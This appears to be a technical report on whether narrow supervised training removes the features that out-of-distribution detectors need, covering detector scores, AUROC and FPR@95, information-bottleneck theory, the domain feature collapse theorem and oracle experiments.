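# Whether narrow training erases the features needed to notice out-of-scope inputs

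## Out-of-scope inputs and how detectors look for them

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of noticing that an input lies outside what a trained model can sensibly handle. A neural network trained only to tell cats from dogs, for example, must divide its confidence between those two labels even when it is shown an airplane. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the network may choose one label with great confidence if the airplane has features that separate cats from dogs, even though it looks like neither. A person would reject the airplane because it has wings or lacks fur, but the network never needed that information during training, since cats and dogs both have fur and neither has wings. Researchers disagree about whether the network still holds the information after training. If it does, a better detector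 can find it; otherwise, the training has to change.

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) traces the field's name to Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), which also proposed the simplest of the detectors described below.

### Kinds of out-of-scope input

An *in-distribution* input comes from the same source as the training data. An *out-of-scope* input is one that the model's task does not cover; the research literature mostly says out-of-distribution, or OOD. Out-of-scope inputs differ a good deal among themselves, and an experiment by Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, shows how. They trained a classifier to recognise types of colon tissue in pathology images, but left a random third of the tissue types out of training.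 They then tested it on two sorts of stranger:

- A handwritten digit is an *out-of-domain* input, meaning one of a different kind altogether.
- An image of a left-out tissue type is an *in-domain new class*. It looks like the training images in every general respect, and only its class is unfamiliar.

The digit stands out because it lacks *domain features*, the properties that all the training images share and that make them recognisable as pathology images. The unseen tissue type has these features, so to catch it, a detector must rely on finer properties, of the sort that separate one tissue from another. The properties that separate the training classes are called *class features*.

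Benchmarks often use the terms near-OOD and far-OOD instead. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on combining several detectors, describes near-OOD inputs as differing from the training data only in their classes, and far-OOD inputs as also differing in general appearance. Yang, Kar and colleagues observe that the usual near and far test sets are both out-of-domain for a classifier trained on data as narrow as colon tissue. In-domain new classes need a separate test. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) built one in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* by holding out classes from the training dataset itself, and they call the task adjacent OOD detection. They criticize older benchmarks for taking OOD inputs from a different dataset, which overlaps so little with the training data that a detector can succeed using features unrelated to the classes.

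### Noticing an odd input and handling it correctly

A blurred image of a familiar tissue is unlike the training data too, but it has a correct label, and the classifier may well predict it. This is a covariate shift, in which the classes stay the same but the appearance of the images changes. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened the test images of CIFAR-10, a ten-class photograph collection, to three levels. The classifier's accuracy was 94% on the original images and fell to 80%, 55% and 38% as brightness increased. Nobody can say at which level the images stopped being in-distribution. At the first level, a detector that rejected every image would have discarded four correct answers for every wrong one.

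Guérin and colleagues conclude that engineers should judge a monitor by the wrong answers it stops, whether or not the input was unusual. Classifiers also fail on ordinary inputs, which a detector of unusual inputs lets through. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction in safety engineering, to software that finds the runway in images taken during landing. It separates checks on the operating conditions, checks for departure from the training data and checks for inputs on which this particular model misbehaves. Li and colleagues note that when inputs change only mildly in appearance, such as images from another hospital, users often want the model to handle them correctly rather than raise an alarm.

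These complications mostly don't apply to the airplane, the digit and the unseen tissue type. No label on the list is right, so the model cannot classify the input correctly, and the only good outcome is for it to detect that the input is out of scope. The argument about lost features depends on these cases.

### The encoder, the head and how they learn

A neural classifier has two parts. The *encoder*, which is most of the network, turns an input $x$ into a list of numbers $z = e(x)$, called the *representation*. In ResNet-18, a small and common image network, $z$ has 512 entries. The *head* is usually a single layer that turns $z$ into one score per class. These scores $f_1(x), \dots, f_C(x)$ are the logits, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities that add up to one:

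$$p(y=c \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_{j} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Here, a *feature* is a property of the input that one can read from $z$, often as a direction in representation space.

In supervised training, every input has a label, and training adjusts the encoder and head together to raise the probability of the correct label. *Self-supervised learning* instead uses a task made from the data themselves, such as matching two differently cropped views of one photograph, and produces an encoder without a class head. *Fine-tuning* takes an encoder that has already learned from broad data and trains it further on a narrower task, which changes the encoder's weights. Freezing the encoder and training only a new head takes less compute.

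Current image models mix these methods. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) compares several classifiers, including a ResNet50 that learned from the labels of the thousand-class ImageNet-1k alone. EVA02-L went through self-supervised training before fine-tuning, while DINOv3-7B has a frozen self-supervised encoder with a newly trained linear head.

### Four detector scores

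Most detectors leave the trained model unchanged and compute a single score for each input. In this report, more ordinary inputs score higher, and detectors classify inputs that score below a chosen threshold as out-of-scope. Two of the four standard scores use the logits, and two use the representation directly.

**Maximum softmax probability.** Hendrycks and Gimpel take the probability of the winning class:

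$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_c \, p(y=c \mid x)$$

Detectors based on softmax probabilities assume that a network spreads its probability more evenly when the input fits no class. Their weakness is that softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so it discards their overall size. Logits of 12, 4 and 3 produce exactly the same probabilities as logits of 9, 1 and 0, with 0.9995 for the top class in both cases, even though the smaller logits might have shown that the second input activated the network less.

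**Energy.** Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keep the overall size. They define

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{c} e^{f_c(x)/T}$$

where $T$ is a constant, often set to 1, and use $-E(x)$ as the score. In the invented example above, the two inputs now score about 12 and 9. Liu and colleagues show a real pair as well: a CIFAR-10 image and a photographed house number, from a network trained on CIFAR-10. The maximum softmax probabilities were 1.0 and 0.99, and the energy scores 11.19 and 7.11.

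**Mahalanobis distance.** A point in representation space can lie on the "dog" side of the boundary and still be far from every dog in the training set. The softmax probability may be very high there. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, therefore measure the distance from $z$ to the nearest class. From the training data they compute the mean representation $\mu_c$ of each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all classes, which records how widely representations scatter around their class means in each direction. The score is

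$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \max_c \; -(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c)$$

The inverse covariance matrix scales distance by how much the training data vary in each direction. Suppose the training data have a variance of 4 along one direction and 0.01 along another. A displacement of one unit adds 0.25 to the squared distance in the first direction and 100 in the second. A feature that barely varies in the training data can therefore add a lot to the distance, provided the out-of-scope input differs from the training data in that feature.

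**Distance to the k-th nearest neighbour.** The Mahalanobis score treats each class as a bell-shaped cloud. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested that assumption and found that the representations did not follow a normal distribution. Their own score makes no assumption about shape. They scale every representation to length one, find the $k$-th closest training example $z_{(k)}$, and use

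$$S_{k\text{NN}}(x) = -\lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert_2$$

with $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10. An ordinary input has many training examples close by. The price is that the detector has to store the representations of the training set.

### Measuring a detector

Two metrics are common in the field. *AUROC* is the chance that a detector scores a random out-of-scope input as more unusual than a random in-distribution one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is random guessing. *FPR@95* is the share of out-of-scope inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. Lower is better, and random guessing gives 95%.

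Suppose five tissue images score 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and five digits score 0.96, 0.80, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.40. There are 25 ways to pair a tissue image with a digit. The top two tissue images outscore all five digits, the next two outscore four each, and the last outscores two, so the tissue image scores higher in 20 of the 25 pairs and the AUROC is 0.80. For FPR@95, the threshold must accept at least 95% of the tissue images, which here means all five, so it is set at 0.60. Three of the five digits score above that, so FPR@95 is 60%. If the lowest tissue score rises from 0.60 to 0.85, AUROC rises to 0.88, but FPR@95 falls to 20% because it depends heavily on the least typical of the ordinary inputs.

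FPR@95 and AUROC can rank detectors differently. When Sun and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on five sets of foreign images, the Mahalanobis score had a better average FPR@95 than maximum softmax probability (38% against 58%) but a worse average AUROC (0.865 against 0.909). Averages also hide large differences between image sets. The Mahalanobis score's FPR@95 was 9% on house numbers and 84% on photographs of places.

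AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores, not their level. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence in the digit it predicted was 91%. The AUROC was still 0.90, because real digits mostly scored higher.

For the colon-tissue classifier, a fine-tuned ResNet50, Yang, Kar and colleagues report these values of FPR@95:

| Score | Unseen tissue type | Handwritten digit |
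|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 59.1% | 38.2% |
| Energy | 61.0% | 41.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 40.8% | 27.7% |
| k-nearest-neighbour distance | 40.0% | 26.7% |

The surprising results are in the right-hand column. Even the best of the four scores lets through 27% of the digits, which no person would mistake for colon tissue. But a detector that guessed would let through 95%, so the representation must still contain something that sets most digits apart.

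New classes from within the training domain remain hard to detect, even with much larger models. Rozumnyi and colleagues collected 655 pictures from ImageNet's validation set that show none of its thousand classes. They ran 21 detectors on eight classifiers trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet. The best combination, a variant of the Mahalanobis score on the frozen DINOv3-7B encoder, accepted 64.4% of the pictures as in-scope.

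### The argument that narrow training erases the evidence

One explanation for such failures puts the blame on training and not on the scores. It has three premises:

1. The training objective does not reward features that the task does not use.
2. Training therefore removes those features from the representation.
3. A detector that reads the representation cannot recover them.

Li and colleagues give a small demonstration of how this might work. They trained a ResNet-18 to classify CIFAR-10 airplanes, cats and trucks, and it reached 95% accuracy. Telling a cat from a truck does not require the features that distinguish a cat from a dog. When they tested the network on dogs, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing, and a plot showed the dogs almost exactly on top of the cats. The result fits the argument but does not establish it. The plot shows only two of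 512 directions, and the AUROC would also be near 0.5 if the cat-dog difference had survived in a few directions but the others had outweighed it in the distance formula. Finding out whether the difference was lost or only outweighed requires a different test, such as a classifier trained on the representations of known cats and dogs.

Premise 1 does not by itself establish premise 2. An objective that doesn't reward a feature may not penalise it either, so a network with spare capacity could keep it. Yang, Kar and colleagues address this with an idealised objective that penalises all the information $z$ holds about the input (its mutual information with the input). They prove that under this objective, domain features vanish completely when all the training data come from one domain. They accept that real training may not compress as much.

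Premise 3 is necessarily true if the features are wholly absent, because two inputs with the same $z$ get the same value from all four scores. Switching from distances to logits does not help, since the head computes the logits from $z$. The premise is false if a feature survives faintly and the detector gives it too little weight. Whether it holds also depends on which layers the detector uses. Lee and colleagues trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and tried to reject images of house numbers. With the Mahalanobis score on the last layer alone, 45% of them got through at the 95% threshold. When they combined the scores of all layers, with weights fitted on validation samples, only 9% did. The earlier layers still held usable evidence that the last layer had either lost or kept too faintly for its score to detect.

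## Why training gives no reason to keep features the task does not use

Information theory, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, makes the argument about unused features exact. Yang and colleagues' theorem on vanishing domain features is mathematically sound, but working out what it implies for a real network takes some care. A two-bit toy input shows the difficulty.

### Entropy and mutual information

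Suppose an image has just two properties. The class bit $c$ records whether its texture is coarse or fine, and the domain bit $d$ records whether it shows tissue or cloth. All four combinations are equally likely. A classifier has to report the texture, so the label $y$ equals $c$.

The *entropy* of a variable is the average number of bits it takes to specify its value:

$$H(x) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

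A fair coin flip has 1 bit of entropy, and the toy image has 2. A coin that lands heads 5% of the time has 0.29 bits, and a variable that never changes has none.

*Mutual information* is the amount by which one variable reduces the entropy of another:

$$I(x;z) = H(x) - H(x \mid z)$$

Here $H(x \mid z)$ is the average entropy that $x$ still has for someone who knows $z$. Four possible representations of the toy image have these values, in bits:

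| Representation $z$ | $I(x;z)$ | $I(z;c)$ | $I(z;d)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both bits | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Class bit only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Domain bit only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Whether the two bits match | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The function in the last row is a standard example. Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, use it to show that two variables can together reveal what neither reveals alone. Anyone who knows the class bit and whether it matches the domain bit can work out the domain bit. So zero mutual information with $d$ does not mean that the encoder ignored $d$.

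*Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) bases its analysis of neural networks on two general properties of mutual information that also matter for detection. One is the data processing inequality, by which no function of $z$, including a detector score, can have more information about $x$ than $z$ has.

The other property is that reversible transformations leave mutual information unchanged. Multiplying one coordinate of $z$ by 0.001 is reversible, so it loses no information. But that coordinate then contributes a million times less to a squared Euclidean distance, so it has almost no effect on a nearest-neighbour detector. Mutual information therefore shows whether a feature is present, but not whether it is strong enough for a given detector to use.

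### The smallest representation that still predicts the label

A representation $z$ is *sufficient* for the label $y$ if the input $x$ doesn't help predict $y$ once $z is known, that is, if $I(x;y \mid z) = 0$. In the toy example, the class bit alone is sufficient, and so are both bits together. A sufficient representation is *minimal* if one can compute it from every other sufficient representation. The class bit alone is minimal, since one can get it from both bits by discarding the domain bit, but the two bits together are not, because the class bit doesn't determine the domain bit.

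The *information bottleneck*, which Naftali Tishby and co-workers proposed in 1999, turns this into an optimisation problem. It looks for the representation with the lowest value of

$$\mathcal{L} = I(x;z) - \beta\, I(z;y)$$

where $\beta$ sets how much a bit about the label is worth compared with a bit of storage. Keeping both toy bits gives a loss of $2-\beta$, and keeping only the class bit gives $1-\beta$, which is lower whatever $\beta$ is. A representation that keeps nothing has a loss of 0, so the class bit is worth keeping once $\beta$ exceeds 1.

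Ordinary classifier training has no such storage term. It minimises cross-entropy, which depends only on the probability the network gives the correct label. Yang and colleagues treat supervised training as a variation of the bottleneck loss, and they rely on this assumption to apply their information-theoretic theorem to neural networks.

### The domain feature collapse theorem

The theorem concerns an input made of domain features $x_d$ and class features $x_y$. It assumes that the two are statistically independent, that the class features determine the label, and that all training data come from one domain. It also assumes full compression: the encoder reaches the lowest bottleneck loss that any sufficient representation can have. Under these conditions,

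$$I(x_d; z) = 0$$

The proof is short once the terms are in place. The input fixes $z$ exactly, so $I(x;z)$ is simply $H(z)$. Every sufficient representation has the same information about the label, so the second term of the loss is the same for all of them, and the best one is the one with the smallest entropy. Since a sufficient $z$ determines the label here, its entropy splits into two parts:

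$$H(z) = H(y) + H(z \mid y)$$

The minimum occurs when $H(z \mid y) = 0$, so $z$ is only a relabelling of $y$. The label depends on $x_y$ alone, and $x_y$ is independent of $x_d$, so $z$ contains no information about $x_d$. Yang and colleagues reach the same result by cases. An encoder that uses only domain features cannot predict the label, and one that mixes domain and class features either uses more bits than necessary or loses some that it needs.

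By this argument, the ideal representation loses more than the theorem's name suggests, because it discards domain features and also every difference between two images of the same class. For six equally common tissue types, it would contain $\log_2 6 \approx 2.6$ bits of information, in a network whose representation has 2,048 entries. Yang, Yu and Desell prove a corresponding result for self-supervised training, which can lose class features instead.

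The theorem depends heavily on the independence assumption. Yang and colleagues illustrate it with Barney, a purple cartoon character that a model might classify as a dinosaur because it ignores the colour. Colour and body shape are easy to imagine as separate features, but tissue texture is harder to place, because a classifier needs it to tell one tissue from another and it also distinguishes tissue from handwritten digits. The definition of domain features excludes any feature that serves both purposes, yet a detector may catch many digits through those shared features.

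The single-domain assumption matters because, when training data span more than one domain, knowing the domain can help predict the label. If half the classes in a training set were types of cloth and half were types of tissue, every sufficient representation would have to keep the domain bit.

### A feature that never varies costs nothing

If the toy training set contains only tissue, $d$ always has the same value. Suppose one encoder outputs only $c$ and another outputs both $c$ and $d$. Both encoders' outputs have an entropy of 1 bit over the training data, because the constant $d$ adds no entropy, and both encoders have a loss of $1-\beta$. They differ only when given cloth, which the first encoder represents the same way as tissue, while the second gives it a value that never occurred in training.

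The bottleneck loss therefore does not distinguish between an encoder that cannot detect cloth and one that would reveal it immediately. Mutual information is averaged over the training distribution, so it does not depend on what an encoder would do on inputs outside it. If $d$ is constant over that distribution, $I(d;z)$ is zero for every encoder, even one that copies the image pixel by pixel.

In their appendix, Yang and colleagues exclude variables with zero entropy. Their theorem therefore covers domain features that vary within the domain, such as the strength of the stain on a pathology slide, but not the fact that every image is a pathology slide, which would distinguish these images from an image of a digit. Even for stain, the theorem restricts the encoder only over the range of strengths in the training data.

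Something other than the bottleneck loss must remove the constant features. In a later paper, *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) give the bottleneck a smaller role. They argue that cross-entropy does little to preserve domain features, while regularisation discourages the network from using capacity on them. Regularisation here includes weight decay, which penalises large weights, and the tendency of gradient descent to find simple solutions.

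They illustrate the argument with a linear model. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the input is $x = y\,a + s$, where $a$ is the direction that separates the classes and $s$ is everything else, independent of the label. The encoder is a matrix $A$, with $z = Ax$, and the head is a vector $w$. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+e^{-y\,w^\top A x}\right)\right] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\left(\lVert w\rVert^2 + \lVert A\rVert_F^2\right)$$

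The first term is the prediction loss and the second is weight decay. Any part of $A$ that responds to directions other than $a$ increases the penalty without improving the prediction, so the best $A$ responds to $a$ alone. If an out-of-scope input differs from the training data by a displacement $\delta$ at right angles to $a$, then $A\delta = 0$ and its representation does not change. This version of the argument does cover features that never vary in training, because the penalty applies to weights and not to bits.

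The argument needs one more condition than the paper gives, though. A feature that has no information about the label by itself is safe to drop only if it also doesn't help remove noise from a useful feature. For example, let one input coordinate be $y+n$ and another be $n$, where $y$ is the label and $n$ is the brightness of the lamp. The second coordinate has no information about the label by itself, but subtracting it from the first gives the label exactly, so training will keep the brightness.

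The linear model can also be used to estimate how long removal takes. If every training input is zero along some direction, the prediction loss has no gradient along it, and only weight decay changes the corresponding weights. Plain gradient descent multiplies them by $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the weight decay. With the starting rate of 0.1 and the weight decay of 0.0005 that Yang and colleagues use for their ResNet-50, the weights halve in about 14,000 steps, or about 1,400 with their momentum setting. Their colon-tissue training lasts roughly 55,000 steps, long enough to remove such a direction almost completely even as the learning rate falls. A hundred steps would barely change the weights. Without weight decay, they would stay at their initial values while the weights along the class directions grew larger, so the feature would become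 relatively faint but would not be erased.

Yang and colleagues name further pressures in deep networks. The head has one row of weights per class, so with six classes, the gradient that reaches the 2,048 entries of $z$ lies in a space of at most six dimensions. Another pressure is data augmentation, which randomly alters training images and keeps their labels. If it changes the colours, a colour that was constant now varies without affecting the label, and keeping it then takes bits. But recolouring an image of tissue does not turn it into cloth or a digit, so augmentation suppresses some domain features but not others.

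In an image network, no single weight represents whether an input is tissue. Filters that respond to cell boundaries can also respond to the strokes of a digit, and training favors keeping them because they help tell tissues apart. The linear argument makes it plausible that training removes unused features, but how much a deep network removes has to be measured.

### What detection errors reveal about the representation

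One way to measure the loss is to work backwards from a detector's mistakes. *Fano's inequality* links the error rate of any guess to the information available for making it. For a property $v$ with $K$ possible values, guessed from $z$ with error rate $P_e$,

$$H_b(P_e) + P_e\log_2(K-1) \;\ge\; H(v) - I(v;z)$$

where $H_b(P_e)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $P_e$. In detection, $v$ has two values, in scope and out of scope, so the second term is zero. If the test inputs are evenly split between the two, $H(v)$ is 1 bit and the inequality becomes

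$$H_b(P_e) \ge 1 - I(v;z)$$

Suppose the representation has 0.1 bits of information about whether an input is in scope. Then $H_b(P_e)$ must be at least 0.9, so every detector is wrong at least about 32% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Yang and colleagues use this to extend their argument to partial compression, where a little domain information remains but not enough for reliable detection.

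The inequality also gives a lower bound on the information in the representation from a detector's error rate. If a detector has 5% errors, the representation has at least $1 - 0.29 = 0.71$ bits. With 40% errors the bound is only 0.03 bits, and with 50% it is zero. In the 50% case, the representation might have no information, or it might have the full bit in a coordinate that the detector doesn't use.

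The colon-tissue classifier shows how much the bound depends on the detector. The nearest-neighbour score has an FPR@95 of 26.7%. Including the 5% of tissue images it rejects, it misclassifies about 16% of an even mixture of tissue and handwritten digits. This proves that the representation has at least 0.37 bits of information about whether an image is tissue or a digit. The energy score, with an FPR@95 of 41.1%, misclassifies about 23% of the same mixture, which proves only 0.22 bits. Its bound is lower because the energy score makes poorer use of the same representation.

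Yang and colleagues are inconsistent on this point. When they present the theory, they write that poor detection implies low information. In their discussion, they correctly concede that their experiments do not measure $I(x_d;z)$ or prove it to be zero, and that a representation might contain a lot of domain information that a detector uses inefficiently. They still emphasise that a broadly trained encoder gives a much higher lower bound than the narrow classifier, but this sets no upper limit on the information in the narrow classifier's representation.

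The 0.37 bits do not contradict the theorem, because they concern different data distributions. The theorem's mutual information is an average over training data from a single domain. Fano's inequality, as used here, needs a mixture of tissue and foreign images, since with only one domain there is nothing to guess. When the toy encoder outputs both bits, its output contains no information about the domain on the training data and one full bit on the mixture.

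### The dispute over compression

The theorem's assumption of full compression would be more plausible if deep networks routinely compressed their inputs. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that they do. They trained small networks, with up to seven layers, to sort 12-bit inputs into two classes. Because there were only 4,096 possible inputs, they could calculate mutual information directly after dividing each neuron's output, which ranged from −1 to 1, into 30 bins. They repeated the calculation for 50 random initialisations.

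During training, the layers first gained information about both the input and the label in a short fitting phase, then lost information about the input in a much longer compression phase. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the loss to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which computes each update from a small sample of the data. They believed that compression largely explained why deep networks do not overfit.

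In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019, first presented in 2018) reran the experiment with the original code, then changed only the neurons' function from tanh to ReLU. Tanh flattens out at −1 and 1, while ReLU, which most modern networks use, sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The tanh network compressed again, but in the ReLU network information about the input only increased. Larger networks trained on handwritten digits showed the same contrast with a different estimation method.

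We can see why in a model with a single hidden neuron. As training increases the weight on the neuron's input, tanh pushes more values toward −1 or 1. Eventually nearly all fall into the two outermost bins, leaving about 1 bit of information in the binned output. ReLU has no upper limit, so larger weights spread the positive values over more bins. Saxe and colleagues also found comparable compression when they computed each update from the whole training set, which rules out random sampling as the main cause.

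Their deeper objection is to mutual information itself. In a network with continuous values and no noise, the mutual information between input and representation is generally infinite, because a number of unlimited precision can encode any amount of detail. Binning the values makes it finite, but the network itself does no binning, and the result changes with the bins chosen. *Information Bottleneck* (2021), which analyses networks whose neurons take a limited set of values, argues that researchers must first solve the estimation problem. Saxe and colleagues doubt that a better estimator would be enough, since the result depends on how much noise one assumes.

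The question is still open. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review, calls the results for supervised networks inconsistent, and *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) attributes this to the difficulty of estimating mutual information in large networks. Classification does not always require compression. *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory* (2021) cites invertible architectures, whose representations allow the input to be reconstructed exactly.

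Westphal and colleagues repeated the small-network experiment with five activation functions. They found compression only for tanh when they used the standard measure, but for all five when they used their own. Their measure is based on the information that input features give jointly but not separately. This changes the meaning of compression, so the result does not settle whether the original kind occurs.

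In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) use a linear decoder, rather than mutual information, to reconstruct small patches of each convolutional layer's input from the layer's output. They score each layer by the share of variance the decoder recovers on new images. For comparison, they replace the layer's trained weights with random ones and fit the decoder again.

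In 10 of 13 models, the decoder recovered slightly less of a layer's input from trained layers than from random ones. The average difference ranged from −0.103 in AlexNet, an early image network, to +0.039 in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. For ResNet-50 it was only −0.003. So much of the loss comes from the architecture, for example where a layer has fewer outputs than its input has directions of variation. But these figures describe one layer at a time, and a stronger decoder would often recover more.

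The comparison between tasks is more relevant to narrow training. In the last layer of ResNet-18, the decoder recovered 93% of the variance when the network was trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and 49% when it was trained on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. Layers with random weights showed nearly the same gap, so the gap comes from the layer's input rather than its own training. The earlier layers of the ten-class network probably pass on patches that vary in fewer directions, which leaves less to reconstruct.

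The total amount of information also does not determine what happens to unused features. Saxe and colleagues trained a network on inputs that had a task-relevant part and an irrelevant part. Information about the irrelevant part fell during training even though total information about the input rose, and it fell while the network was learning the task, not in a later phase. This is direct evidence that training can suppress what a task does not use. But the irrelevant part varied from one training input to the next, so suppressing it removed noise. A feature that all the training data share creates no such noise, and the experiment did not test one.

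## Erased, weakened or unread: three explanations of a missed input

When a detector accepts a handwritten digit as colon tissue, the feature that distinguishes the digit from tissue may be missing from the representation. It may also be present but too weak to change the result, or present at full strength in a part of the representation the detector doesn't use. The detector's score looks the same in all three cases, but each needs a different fix.

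### The three cases in two dimensions

Suppose a network has learned to tell coarse tissue from fine tissue, and represents each image by two numbers. The first is the class feature. It averages 3 for coarse tissue and −3 for fine tissue, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each class. The second is the domain feature. Now the network receives images of coarse cloth, whose first number varies exactly as it does for coarse tissue. Whether a detector can catch the cloth depends on the second number:

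| Case | Second number, tissue | Second number, cloth |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | always 0 | always 0 |
| Weakened | mean 0, standard deviation 0.01 | mean 0.1, standard deviation 0.01 |
| Unread | mean 0, standard deviation 0.5 | mean 5, standard deviation 0.5 |

A feature is *erased* if inputs that differ only in that feature have the same distribution of $z$. Let $v$ record whether a coarse image shows cloth or tissue. If $v$ is erased, then $I(v;z) = 0$ among the coarse images, and no detector that reads only $z$ can tell cloth from tissue better than by guessing. Telling them apart requires another representation, from an earlier layer, a different network or new training. Some features can be erased without loss. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020) gives the example of the temperature on a distant planet, which a classifier should ignore even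 when it is abnormal.

A feature is *weakened* if it survives but makes only a small difference compared with the other variation in $z$. In the table's middle row, the average squared Euclidean distance from the class mean is 0.25 for coarse tissue and 0.26 for cloth, so this distance is useless for detecting cloth. The Mahalanobis distance rescales both coordinates, and the averages become 2 and 102. Rescaling works here because the spread of tissue along the feature's direction is smaller than the gap between tissue and cloth. If tissue and cloth each had a standard deviation of 0.1 in that direction, the gap would be only one standard deviation. The best possible AUROC would then be 0.76 at any scale, and improving on it would take retraining.

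A feature is *unread* if it is present at a useful strength but the detector's score does not respond to it. In the last row, cloth lies ten standard deviations from tissue, but if the head computes its logits from the first number alone, the softmax and energy scores do not separate cloth from coarse tissue. A distance score would detect the cloth, so this case needs only a better detector. The categories overlap somewhat, since a weakened feature is also unread by any detector that doesn't rescale.

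Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, found a weakened signal of this kind in a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. They ranked the 512 directions (principal components) of its final representation by how much the training images varied along them. A simple classifier using the top nine classified 94.1% of images correctly, the same as with all 512. Using only the other 503, it classified 20.5% correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

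Those 503 directions were nevertheless better than the top nine for detecting house numbers. When Kamoi and Kobayashi recomputed the components after subtracting the class means, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.941 on the low-variance directions and 0.881 on the top nine. Euclidean distance, which the low-variance directions hardly affect, reached 0.893. After training on ten classes, directions that were nearly useless for classification still held evidence for detecting house numbers, and the Mahalanobis score's rescaling was enough to recover it.

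### The oracle test

To estimate how much of a detector's error each cause explains, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they used as an *oracle*, on labelled representations of both in-distribution and out-of-scope images, then tested it on new images from the same two sources. An ordinary detector has no access to the out-of-scope images in advance. The representations came from two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet-1k. The out-of-scope images came from ImageNet-OOD, whose classes are not in ImageNet-1k, from Textures, and from iNaturalist's images of plants and animals.

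Li and colleagues also gave the Mahalanobis score some help. They computed principal components from the in-distribution and out-of-scope representations together, and kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the highest AUROC. If $A$ stands for AUROC, the error of the ordinary Mahalanobis score splits into three parts:

$$1-A_{\text{Maha}} = \underbrace{(1-A_{\text{oracle}})}_{\text{indistinguishable features}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{selected}}-A_{\text{Maha}})}_{\text{irrelevant features}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{oracle}}-A_{\text{selected}})}_{\text{other}}$$

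Suppose the ordinary score is 0.75, the score after selection is 0.87 and the oracle score is 0.92. The total error of 0.25 then consists of 0.08 from indistinguishable features, 0.12 from irrelevant features and 0.05 from other causes.

In the actual experiment, selecting components raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the vision transformers, it nearly closed the gap to the oracle. The last layer therefore still contained much of the evidence that the ordinary score didn't capture.

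Irrelevant directions can make a clear difference hard to detect. Suppose a representation has 512 independent, normally distributed directions, and out-of-scope inputs differ by five standard deviations in just one of them. That direction alone would give an AUROC of almost 1. The Mahalanobis score, however, adds up the squared distances in all 512 directions. For ordinary inputs, this total averages 512 with a standard deviation of 32. The unusual direction raises the average by only 25, so the AUROC drops to about 0.7.

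Which directions are irrelevant to detection depends on the inputs that turn up, since a striped surface and an unfamiliar animal differ from the training images in different ways. For the small vision transformer ViT-S/16, the 32 components chosen using ImageNet-OOD improved detection on ImageNet-OOD but worsened it on Textures and iNaturalist. Li and colleagues also tried Relative Mahalanobis and ViM, two published scores that use only in-distribution data to downweight unhelpful directions, but these gave the vision transformers little or no improvement on ImageNet-OOD. So a feature can be unread, and no one may know how to build a detector that reads it until the out-of-scope inputs arrive.

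### How far to trust the oracle

The Mahalanobis score barely detected dogs in the ResNet-18 trained on airplanes, cats and trucks. Even an oracle might not reveal whether training had erased the difference between cats and dogs. Suppose the network represented dogs exactly like cats. A linear oracle could still learn to separate dogs from airplanes and trucks, and if the three training classes were equally common, its AUROC would be

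$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 0.5 \approx 0.83$$

A detector built this way would reject the cats along with the dogs. The same problem affects the ImageNet experiments. An oracle is scored on separating an unfamiliar animal from a thousand classes, most of which are nothing like it, so its score may understate what the representation has lost.

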